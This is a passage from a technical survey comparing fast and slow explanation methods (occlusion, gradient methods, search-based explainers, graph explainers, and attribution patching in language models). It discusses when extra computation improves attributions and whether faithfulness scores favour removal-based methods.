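With 50 regions, PhaseWin is clearly worth using, since it beats D-RISE, the object-detection version of RISE, with about a ninth of the passes. The paper reports that PhaseWin keeps over 95% of greedy search's quality for about 20% of the computation. Here it keeps 92% of the quality for 21% of the computation, and of the three datasets tested with this model, it reaches 95% with 50 regions only on RefCOCO.

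With 100 regions, PhaseWin is not on the Pareto front, because greedy search with 50 regions scores higher with fewer passes. Doubling the number of regions multiplied PhaseWin's passes by more than five, compared with about four for greedy search, although the paper describes PhaseWin's cost as near-linear. The settings may be partly responsible, because in the 2026 paper PhaseWin retests regions from a larger group and stops later when there are 100 regions.

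### Narrowing the search first

Another way to save time is to rule out most features with a fast method and search only among the rest. *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for graphs. It weakens each message between neighbouring nodes in turn and records how much the prediction changes. The messages with the largest effects define a small subgraph, and the explainer then scores the nodes inside it using a sampled version of Shapley values. Feng and colleagues report that this takes much less time than existing explainers, with comparable fidelity.

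The paper describes the first stage as a single forward pass, but its algorithm runs the model again for every edge in every layer. A molecule with 26 bonds carries 52 messages per layer, so a three-layer network needs 156 passes. That is still far fewer than the 2,400 passes SubgraphX can use in one step. But the first stage shares occlusion's weakness. If two edges are each enough to trigger a flag, it may discard both, and the second stage cannot restore them.

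*PIME* (2026) explains models that diagnose disorders from brain scans. Brain networks are so densely connected that the number of possible subgraphs is enormous. PIME runs a tree search like SubgraphX's, but it cuts off unpromising branches based on similarity to typical examples the model has learned.

A third option is to reduce the computation needed to score each set. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to whole subgraphs. The earlier method adds up the contributions of every route that information can take within the subgraph, so for $|S|$ nodes and a network of $L$ layers, the computation grows with $|S|^L$. The new method combines the routes layer by layer, so it grows only with $L|S|^2$. For ten nodes and seven layers, that is 700 units of work instead of ten million. In the paper's timings, the new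 method was much faster than GNNExplainer and about as fast as a simple gradient method. It needs access to the model's internals and doesn't find subgraphs itself, but a search could use it in place of sampled Shapley values and would avoid the 200 passes they require for each subgraph.

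## When the slower method explains better

Extra passes through the network can improve an explanation only if the output behaves differently far from the real input than near it. Three small functions show when this happens.

### Three functions worked by hand

For a linear function $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, Input×Gradient and occlusion both give feature $i$ a score of $w_i x_i$, so occlusion's extra passes don't improve the explanation. A search doesn't improve it either, because removing a group of features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. The best group of ten is therefore the ten features with the highest scores.

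The function $\min(1, 2x)$, the earlier example of saturation, has a gradient of 0 at $x = 1$, so Input×Gradient gives the feature a score of 0, while occlusion correctly gives it 1.

Both the gradient and occlusion fail for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the point $(1, 1)$. The gradient is 0 for both features, and removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both methods give each feature a score of 0. But removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients moves the two features together from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The gradient for each feature is 1 along the first half of that path and 0 along the second, so each feature scores 0.5.

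| Function and input | Input×Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Drop when all features go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ at $x = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\min(1, 2x)$ at $x = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

More passes therefore help only if the explainer spends them in the right place. A thousand single-feature removals would never reveal a redundant pair.

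When a network's output levels off, its gradients shrink, but the ranking of features stays the same if every gradient shrinks by the same factor. For example, when a two-class model converts its internal score into a probability $p$, the conversion multiplies every gradient by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Gradients mislead when part of the network has levelled off for some features but not others. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in real models.

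### Twelve explainers on ten real graphs

Amara and colleagues compared occlusion and gradient methods in GraphFramEx (2022). They trained a graph convolutional network on each of ten real datasets: three citation networks, two networks of Wikipedia pages, three collections of university web pages, a graph of Facebook pages, and a graph of actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages. For each dataset, they explained the predictions for 100 test nodes, cut each explanation to ten edges, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

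Three of the twelve explainers don't use the model. One assigns random scores, one ranks edges by their distance from the explained node, and the third, personalised PageRank, scores edges by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at that node would pass near them. Another three are gradient methods: saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. The other six are occlusion, GNNExplainer, a simpler GNNExplainer that scores only edges, PGExplainer (which trains a separate network to produce masks), PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX. Amara and colleagues scored the explainers in four settings, combining soft or hard masks with a focus on either the model's prediction or the true label.

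Occlusion scored best when the task was to explain the model's own prediction with a hard mask, but it took about 10,000 times as long as saliency. That ratio depends on how many edges occlusion has to remove. Saliency, however, had the highest characterization score averaged over all datasets and settings, and the best balance of speed and quality. Gradient methods as a group did better than perturbation methods.

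Occlusion's win came in an important setting, because the model's own prediction is the natural target for a test of faithfulness and a hard mask is what a user gets from a plain list of ten edges. Occlusion also beat saliency on three individual datasets, Wisconsin, Actor and Facebook, when the focus was the model. These datasets have little in common. Wisconsin has 251 nodes and Facebook has 22,470, and the model was right about 93% of the Facebook pages but only 29% of the actors. A user could not have predicted from size or accuracy that occlusion would be worth the extra time.

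### Why saliency found necessary explanations

Saliency was by far the best at finding necessary explanations, while occlusion, Grad-CAM and PageRank were better at finding sufficient ones. Occlusion's result is surprising because the method scores an edge by the effect of removing it, which is a test of necessity. Redundancy could explain this. If several edges carry the same evidence, occlusion scores all of them near zero, so the evidence remains after the ten edges it selects are removed.

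The other possibility is that some of saliency's lead comes from isolating the node instead of identifying what the model relied on. Only saliency, occlusion and the distance ranking reached a fidelity+ above 0.6 in any setting, and the distance ranking ignores the model. A paper in Cora has about four links on average, so removing the ten nearest edges usually cuts it off from the rest of the graph, which can change the prediction whether or not those edges mattered. Saliency may have a similar effect. In this comparison it scored nodes and gave each edge the average score of its two ends, so edges around a high-scoring node tend to rank high together. Amara and colleagues observed that its explanations usually formed almost a single connected piece.

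The explainers differed much less in sufficiency, because most had a fidelity− close to 0. The model can often make the same prediction from a node's own features alone, in which case almost any ten edges would count as sufficient.

The type of network also mattered, so a ranking of explainers from one design may not carry over to another. In an additional test on Cora, saliency's sufficiency fell on the graph convolutional network, which was used for the main results. GNNExplainer did well on sufficiency only with a graph attention network. Integrated Gradients did much better on a graph isomorphism network, which sums the neighbours' representations instead of averaging them.

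### Wrong predictions from inaccurate models

Several models in the comparison were poor classifiers. Accuracy was 80% on Cora, 54% on Wisconsin, 38% on Squirrel (one of the Wikipedia networks) and 29% on Actor, where random guessing among the five classes would get 20%. The average over the ten datasets was 61%. If the explained nodes were typical of the test sets, nearly 400 of the 1,000 explained predictions were wrong.

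Amara and colleagues evaluated correct and incorrect predictions separately on five of the datasets. The explainers generally scored lower on the incorrect ones, and only saliency maintained its performance. They attribute this to saliency's access to the model's internals, and warn that tests on inaccurate models favour gradient methods. That access can't be the whole reason, because Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM also have it and did not maintain their performance. Incorrect predictions also tend to be less confident, so they may flip more easily when edges are removed, which would help a method whose strength is necessary explanations.

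Saliency's overall lead is probably partly due to the number of mistakes the model made in the sample. With an accurate model, the lead would likely be smaller or disappear.

### Fraud at eBay and planted shapes

The ranking changed on the eBay graph, where Amara and colleagues explained only frauds that the model had correctly flagged. GNNExplainer was by far the best method there, and its explanations were necessary as well as sufficient. Perturbation methods as a group beat gradient methods.

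They trace this to how the explainers score edges. GNNExplainer learns separate scores for edges and node features, while their versions of saliency and Integrated Gradients derive edge scores from the node features. This works badly for Integrated Gradients on the eBay graph, because the account, token and address nodes contain only zeros. With a baseline of zero, those nodes score zero, so each edge gets half the score of its transaction. Transaction T's four edges would all tie, and the explanation would not show whether the payment token or the email address mattered more. Taking gradients with respect to edge weights would avoid the problem with no extra passes. GNNExplainer's better result is therefore good evidence for scoring edges directly, but weaker evidence that 200 rounds of optimisation are worth the time.

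The eBay model classified 95.3% of cases correctly, but a model that called every transaction legitimate would be right about 98.5% of the time, because only 1.48% of the transactions are fraudulent.

On the synthetic graphs, PageRank had the best characterization score, the best balance of speed and quality, and the closest match to the planted shapes, while saliency was among the least accurate on every one of these datasets. This is because the planted shape always surrounds the explained node, so an explainer can find it by staying close to that node, without using the model. Every node also has the same constant features, which gives feature-based methods little information. A slow explainer that beats saliency on these graphs may therefore not beat it on real ones.

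### Explaining nodes and explaining whole graphs

All of these results come from classifying single nodes. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tested twelve explainers on both nodes and whole graphs, using eight network designs and six synthetic datasets. They excluded every model with a training accuracy below 95% and explained only correct predictions, so inaccurate models could not distort the ranking. The explainers included SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and six gradient variants, but not occlusion.

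Plausibility was measured by how well an explanation matched a planted pattern. For whole graphs, fidelity combined necessity and sufficiency as a characterization score with equal weights does.

| Task | Best on average across network designs | Best single result, plausibility | Best single result, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying whole graphs | SubgraphX | Saliency on edges | Integrated Gradients on edges |
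| Classifying nodes | GNNExplainer | Grad-CAM | GNNExplainer |

On whole graphs, the search method was the most dependable across designs, although a gradient method produced the best single result on both measures. On nodes, GNNExplainer had the best average, but gradient methods did better as a category, partly because PGExplainer's poor results lowered the average for perturbation methods. Longa and colleagues suggest that gradients suit node tasks because only a small neighbourhood can affect the prediction. A label for a whole graph can depend on parts that are far apart, so there is more for a search to find. SubgraphX's strong results on molecules, where the model also labels whole graphs, fit this pattern.

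The node results are less reliable than the graph results. For nodes, fidelity measures only sufficiency, because removing an explanation could delete the node being classified, and Longa and colleagues note that sufficiency alone favours larger explanations. They also kept only the best-explained class for each combination of dataset, network and explainer, which hides a common failure. Networks often learn the pattern for one class and predict the other by default when that pattern is missing, so there is little in the input that could explain a default prediction.

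A pattern planted in a dataset may not correctly explain a network's predictions. In one dataset, the label depends on whether a graph contains one, two, or more than two star-shaped clusters. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks only the stars, every network put every example in the class for three or four stars, even examples with just one. The networks had learned to use the rest of the graph as well, so an explainer that returned exactly the planted stars would have misreported what the networks relied on.

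### Single genes and pathways

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) shows when Integrated Gradients improves on saliency. The paper compares saliency, Integrated Gradients, LRP and GNNExplainer, again without occlusion. Its synthetic gene networks contain four kinds of planted signal: a single gene, a hub with its neighbours, a pathway of interacting genes, and a cascade in which the signal grows from one gene to the next.

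For the single gene, saliency put the right gene first every time, GNNExplainer 90% of the time, and Integrated Gradients and LRP 70%. The order changed for signals spread over several genes. These are the shares of total importance that each method gave to the true genes:

| Signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | LRP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
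| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The extra passes may not explain Integrated Gradients' gain, because LRP matches it with a single backward pass. GNNExplainer's optimisation did slightly better than saliency on pathways, about the same on cascades, and worse on hubs. The test did not include Input×Gradient, which did far better than saliency in the July 2026 benchmark. It might have captured much of the same gain because, like Integrated Gradients, it multiplies by the feature's value.

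On real breast cancer data, Higgins and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients assigned 4 to 11 times as much importance to the neighbourhoods of four known cancer genes as to the rest of the network, while saliency assigned about twice as much. But when they ranked all genes, Integrated Gradients scored about 0.3 at separating those neighbourhoods from the rest, worse than both chance (0.5) and saliency (about 0.6). Matching known cancer genes tests only whether an explanation is plausible, because the model may have relied on other genes.

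### Attribution patching, a shortcut with a known right answer

In the graph studies, nobody knows what the model really relied on, so researchers have to judge explanations by a proxy score. Research on the internals of language models allows a more direct test, because researchers can compute the slow method's answer exactly and measure how much the fast method's answer differs from it.

Here the features are internal components of the model, including attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP neurons, which process each token separately. Activation patching measures a component's effect by swapping its activation, the value it computes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use one prompt about which country Barcelona is in and another about Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the Barcelona prompt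 with one neuron's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing run, and records how much less likely "Spain" becomes.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient. If $a_i$ is the component's activation on the first prompt, $a_i'$ its activation on the second, and $F$ the output score, the exact effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta_i = F(a_i') - F(a_i), \qquad \hat{\Delta}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$$

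Activation patching is a form of occlusion that uses the other prompt's value as the replacement, and attribution patching is the matching version of Input×Gradient. Activation patching is exact but takes one forward pass per component. Attribution patching approximates the results for all components with two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Counting each neuron separately at each token, Kramár and colleagues arrive at 2.7 billion neurons to test for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

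The test is biased because it treats the slower method, activation patching, as correct. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, as in $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, both methods score both components at zero and agree perfectly. A small error therefore means that the faster method reproduces activation patching, but not always that it explains the model.

### Where the shortcut fails

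The two methods can agree weakly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares them on the connections between components and reports an $R^2$ of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The shortcut overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the worst outlier, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value. The function $\min(1, 2x)$ does the same as $x$ rises from 0 to 1. Its gradient at 0 predicts a change of 2, but the actual change is 1. The shortcut still did better than an established automated method at identifying the relevant connections, which depends more on the ranking of effects than on their exact sizes.

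Kramár and colleagues were more concerned about important components that the shortcut misses than about false alarms. A user can catch a false alarm by patching the top candidates exactly, but that check won't include the components the shortcut missed. One of the two common causes they found is saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change has almost no effect, while the full swap may redirect its attention completely.

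The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates this reduction by only 10%, giving 0.99 instead of 0.90, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a related problem. The attention weights in a head add up to 1, so when one token loses attention, others gain it. If the others carry similar information, the output hardly changes and the gradient vanishes, even though the attention score matters. This resembles the redundant pair in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

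Errors on individual attention heads can change a study's conclusions. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a head in GPT-2 that responds to repeated words. Exact patching ranks it 7th in importance, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 heads would miss it.

### Repairs to the backward pass

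Some repairs need few or no extra passes. For saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less than two extra forward passes for all heads. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, even the unrepaired shortcut, followed by exact checks of the top candidates, found the most important components with less computation than the other methods they tried. The repairs reduced the number of missed components.

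Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the number of passes the same but replace the gradient in the backward pass with coefficients from LRP, which treats attention weights and some other changing quantities as constants. They tested this on 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. This was an extreme case, but RelP also did better on models from other families. Correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, so they could all be twice as large as they should be and still score 0.956. For ranking components, though, the better backward pass here recovered most of what activation patching would have found.

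The 2025 repair for shifting attention did much worse when Zhang and Wang compared it with exact patching of single heads, with larger errors than the unrepaired shortcut on 12 of 13 tasks. They point out that its designers were instead trying to find whole circuits of components that reproduce a behaviour. A repair that gives credit to redundant components will appear inaccurate when measured against a method that gives them none.

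### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and not from the component itself. They therefore add a second-order term. With $\delta$ for the change in activation and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

For $f = x^2$, moving from $x = 1$ to $x = 0$ changes the output by −1. The gradient predicts −2, and the second-order correction adds 1, which gives the exact change. For $\min(1, 2x)$, the same move also changes the output by −1, but the first and second derivatives are both zero at $x = 1$, so the gradient predicts no change and the correction adds nothing. Splitting the move into five equal steps and taking new derivatives at the start of each would give an estimate of −0.8.

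They tested both versions on fourteen pairings of a model and a task. The table gives the average error for six of them, measured on the five most important heads as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the fact task it has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Shortcut | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
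|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

More steps clearly help on the name task, but a single step more than doubled the error on Pythia, where the change in activation was too large for the approximation. On factual recall, no method tested brought the error below about 30%. The five-step correction and Integrated Gradients perform almost equally well, so the gain seems to come from following the path between the two activations, regardless of the formula.

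The case for these corrections is weaker when they are compared with exact patching. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step version and ten for the five-step version. Patching a head exactly takes one forward pass and leaves no error. To know the true effects, they had to patch the heads exactly in all fourteen pairings, including those with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They call Integrated Gradients infeasible on the largest models, at about 25 GPU-days per task, but they ran the five-step correction on those models, and it takes as many backward passes as ten steps of Integrated Gradients.

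Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads whose second-order term is large relative to the first estimate. But this test requires computing the second-order term for every head, which already provides the one-step correction. The test is more useful for choosing which heads to patch exactly.

### A few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine the fast and slow methods. They noticed that on a single prompt, the shortcut's errors tend to have the same sign, so a few exact measurements can improve the estimates for components that nobody measures. Their procedure has four steps:

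1. Estimate every component's effect with the shortcut.
2. Patch a small sample of components exactly, drawn evenly from those with large and small estimates.
3. Take the median error in the sample and add it to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

If the errors in a sample of five were 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.40 (invented numbers), the median would be 0.02, a sensible correction for a typical component, but the single outlier would raise the mean to 0.09. In the experiments, the median beat the mean in all nine settings.

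The sample also has to be representative. Taking the correction from the components with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks with Gemma-2-9B.

With 256 exact measurements in layers of up to 14,336 neurons, the procedure lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates. On a model with 32 billion parameters the reduction was 14% to 18%. The savings in time depend heavily on the task. This table shows the procedure's error and time on Gemma-2-9B, and how long exact checks alone take to bring the error down to 1% of the total effect:

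| Task | Error with the correction | Seconds per layer | Seconds per layer for exact checks alone to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 0.94% | 2.08 | 16.37 |
| Recalling a fact | 1.20% | 1.30 | 21.84 |
| Matching verb to subject | 0.71% | 1.25 | 0.43 |

Subject-verb agreement needed only 32 exact checks, because a few neurons account for nearly all the effect, but factual recall needed 5,664. Both approaches almost always found the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a short list gains little from the correction. The correction helps researchers who need to know how large the effects are across the whole layer.

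Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct estimates on later prompts without new measurements. For factual recall, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Where the correction helped, they project that after 500 to 2,700 prompts it would have saved as much computation as the initial measurements required. On the recipient task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts probably differed from the errors on the others.

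## Whether the quality scores favour the slower methods

Much of the evidence for occlusion and search comes from scores such as fidelity, which depend on removing features, as the two methods themselves do. If this similarity accounts for part of their higher scores, those scores are weaker evidence that the methods give better explanations.

### The circularity objection

The objection has four steps:

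1. Researchers usually can't observe what a model relied on, so they measure a substitute, which is how much the prediction changes when they remove features.
2. Occlusion and search choose features by taking the same measurement.
3. A method that chooses features by some measurement will tend to score well on it, even if the measurement is a poor guide to what the model relied on.
4. A high fidelity score is therefore weaker evidence for these methods than for a gradient method, which does not use the score.

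Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on two tests. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word flips the label. The other correlates each word's importance with the drop in the output when only that word is removed. Occlusion defines importance as that drop, so its correlation is always perfect. On film review sentences its correlation was 1.000, against 0.527 for LIME and 0.369 for Integrated Gradients, but this gap doesn't show whether occlusion gives better explanations.

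The standard scores are calculated by removing many words at once, and occlusion has little advantage on them. In the same experiments, occlusion scored 0.509 on comprehensiveness, slightly below Integrated Gradients at 0.525. The objection therefore applies only weakly to occlusion, but it applies fully to searches such as Parallel Local Search, which test whole sets of words with the same formula the evaluator uses.

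Gradient methods can also benefit from a test that matches their design. Some researchers use completeness as a test of quality, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method with that property, such as Integrated Gradients, passes automatically. Removal tests do not always favour removal methods, since Input×Gradient did well on the pertinence score of Nerini and colleagues.

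### If the score defines a good explanation

Zhou and Shah reply that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, an explainer should maximise them. Their explainer uses beam search to look for a word ranking that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 partial rankings with the best scores, tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence.

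An explainer that optimises a score may do well because of quirks in the formula, so Zhou and Shah also ran tests that the search had not been optimised for. In one, they removed words in order of importance until the model's prediction changed. In another, they gave each review a random label and inserted a sentence that matched it, such as "I like this movie." A model trained on these reviews can predict the labels only by using the inserted sentence, so the correct explanation is known.

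| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) | Words removed before the label flips | Inserted words found, both classes | Inserted words found, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% | 70% | 77% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 60% | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 72% | 79% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 72% | 84% |
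| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 67% | 92% |

The beam search flipped the label with the fewest removals, so its advantage was not limited to the two scores it was maximising. Its results on the inserted sentences were mixed. It did best when only one class had them, because removing the sentence then made the review look like the other class. When both classes had them, removal left a review with no evidence for either class, and the search fell behind occlusion, LIME and even the plain gradient, which has by far the worst comprehensiveness in the table. Ranking explainers by comprehensiveness can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how well they identify what the model used.

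The reply also assumes that researchers agree on one score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how well the importance scores $\phi$ predict the effect of a random change $I$ to the input:

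$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\phi^\top I - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

A lower score is better, but the ranking depends on which changes the evaluator samples. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, occlusion gives both features 0 and Integrated Gradients gives both 0.5. Removing one feature leaves the output unchanged, so the squared error is 0 for occlusion and 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so the squared error is 1 for occlusion and 0 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients therefore scores better only if more than one in five samples removes both features.

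Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of score must be based on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

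If a fraud analyst wants to know which edges the flag depends on, a search for a necessary set answers that question directly, and it doesn't matter that the search and the score use the same formula. The shared formula does matter when researchers use the score to claim that the search better reflects what the model relied on.

### Removing words from a one-word input

A model's output on a reduced input may also be a poor guide to what it has learned. A sentence with nine in ten words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in ordinary training data. On such inputs, a model's output depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights, but Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They are unconvinced by the more usual complaint, that when confidence falls, nobody can tell whether the model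 lost evidence or reacted to a strange input. For a given trained model, they point out, the removal plainly caused the fall.

Their example is a model trained on a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, the evaluator replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. The input is then always a single mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starts, both give "dreadful" a 0.98 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90 (the numbers are invented). The comprehensiveness of the explanation "dreadful" is then 0.48 for the first copy and 0.08 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

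Graph models have the same problem. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) removed edges from graphs with planted patterns, starting with the irrelevant ones. A model that relied only on the pattern should have kept its accuracy, but accuracy fell. They also found that when a model received only the toxic fragment of a toxic molecule, its internal representation of the fragment was closer to those of non-toxic molecules. A correct explanation could therefore fail a sufficiency test.

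### Training on reduced inputs

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on every text twice, once whole and once with most of its words removed at random, so that reduced inputs become familiar. This lowered the models' accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points. They then reran the explainers with the same limits on passes as before. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, first for the ordinary model and then for the one trained on reduced texts.

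| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.0 → 43.2 | 82.2 → 75.3 | 87.4 → 84.6 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 16.8 → 12.2 | 52.0 → 36.3 | 55.8 → 31.6 | 72.8 → 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 → 20.9 | 47.6 → 34.0 | 42.8 → 26.5 | 56.3 → 38.7 |
| FEVER | 17.8 → 13.7 | 33.9 → 22.1 | 32.5 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 15.5 → 11.8 | 39.8 → 28.6 | 35.3 → 22.2 | 40.0 → 27.0 |

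Random search lost 24 points on BoolQ, and Parallel Local Search lost 25. Hase and colleagues argue that this happens because an ordinary model never learned to handle inputs with words removed, which makes it easier to find a set of words whose removal reduces its confidence to zero. Even so, Parallel Local Search stayed ahead on every dataset except MultiRC, where LIME overtook it, and it kept the best sufficiency on all five.

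These results weaken the objection but do not remove it. Parallel Local Search's lead over Integrated Gradients in comprehensiveness shrank on every dataset, by about a fifth on SNLI and about half on FEVER. Some of its advantage on ordinary models therefore probably came from strange inputs, but at least half remained when the inputs were familiar. Strange inputs could account for less of the advantage than the shrinkage suggests, because a model that has learned to cope with missing words loses less confidence when words are removed, whichever explainer chose them. Even with familiar inputs, the search still optimises the evaluator's formula, which Hase and colleagues consider reasonable once the model has trained on reduced inputs.

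In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained models in a similar way on 16 text datasets, hiding anything from none to all of the words. To measure faithfulness, they masked the most important words, recomputed the importance of the rest, and repeated this until no words remained. Explainers based on occlusion were generally more faithful than gradient methods, although some gradient methods also improved. Madsen and colleagues attribute occlusion's gain to the training, since occlusion depends on the model's response to masked text. But the faithfulness score depends on the same response, so the training improves both the method and the test. The result shows that occlusion benefits from familiar inputs, but not how much of its lead comes from its similarity to the test.

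The result was quite different on graphs. To compute GInX-Eval scores, Amara, El-Assady and Ying removed the edges each explainer ranked highest from the training and test graphs, trained the model further on what remained, and measured how far its accuracy fell. On five of six datasets, the gradient methods and occlusion scored lowest, below GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. The ordinary faithfulness score had ranked the gradient methods and occlusion above those two. Occlusion dropped in the ranking along with the gradient methods, which doesn't fit the idea that ordinary scores favour slow methods as a group.

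GInX-Eval is not very sensitive, though. On all but one of the datasets with known correct explanations, removing random edges hurt performance about as much as removing the planted ones, so even a perfect explainer would barely have scored better than picking edges at random. The extra training also changes the model, so the test measures how useful the edges are for predicting the label once the model can adapt. The original model may have relied on something else.

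### Pathway rerouting

A mask can preserve a model's output while changing how the model arrives at it. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). To provoke it, they built an explainer that directly optimises the insertion score, adding pixels instead of regions. It learns five soft masks, each nested inside the next, using 100 rounds of gradient descent per mask.

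They then tested whether each explainer's mask still depended on the parts of the network behind the original prediction:

1. Run the network on the intact image and switch off channels in a late layer one by one, each time choosing the channel that lowers the prediction most, until the predicted class has lost half its probability.
2. Keep those channels off and measure the mask's insertion score again.
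3. Divide the new score by the original one to get the ratio $\rho$.

A $\rho$ of 0.4 means that the mask keeps 40% of its score without those channels. A value near 1 means that the masked image produces the same label by another route. Switching off the same number of random channels gave a ratio of about 0.99 for every method. These are the results on 3,000 ImageNet pictures for each of two networks:

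| Explainer | Insertion, VGG16 | $\rho$, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | $\rho$, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.408 |
| Insertion optimiser | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Insertion optimiser, constrained | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

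The optimiser had by far the best insertion scores, and about 80% of each score remained without the channels that had supported the prediction. In a second test, Zhang and McMillan gave it an all-black picture and asked for each ImageNet category in turn. On convolutional networks, it produced the requested label in 93% to 100% of cases by blending the black picture with a plain reference colour. This is the strongest evidence against defining a good explanation by its score, because an explainer can get an excellent score from a picture that contains no object.

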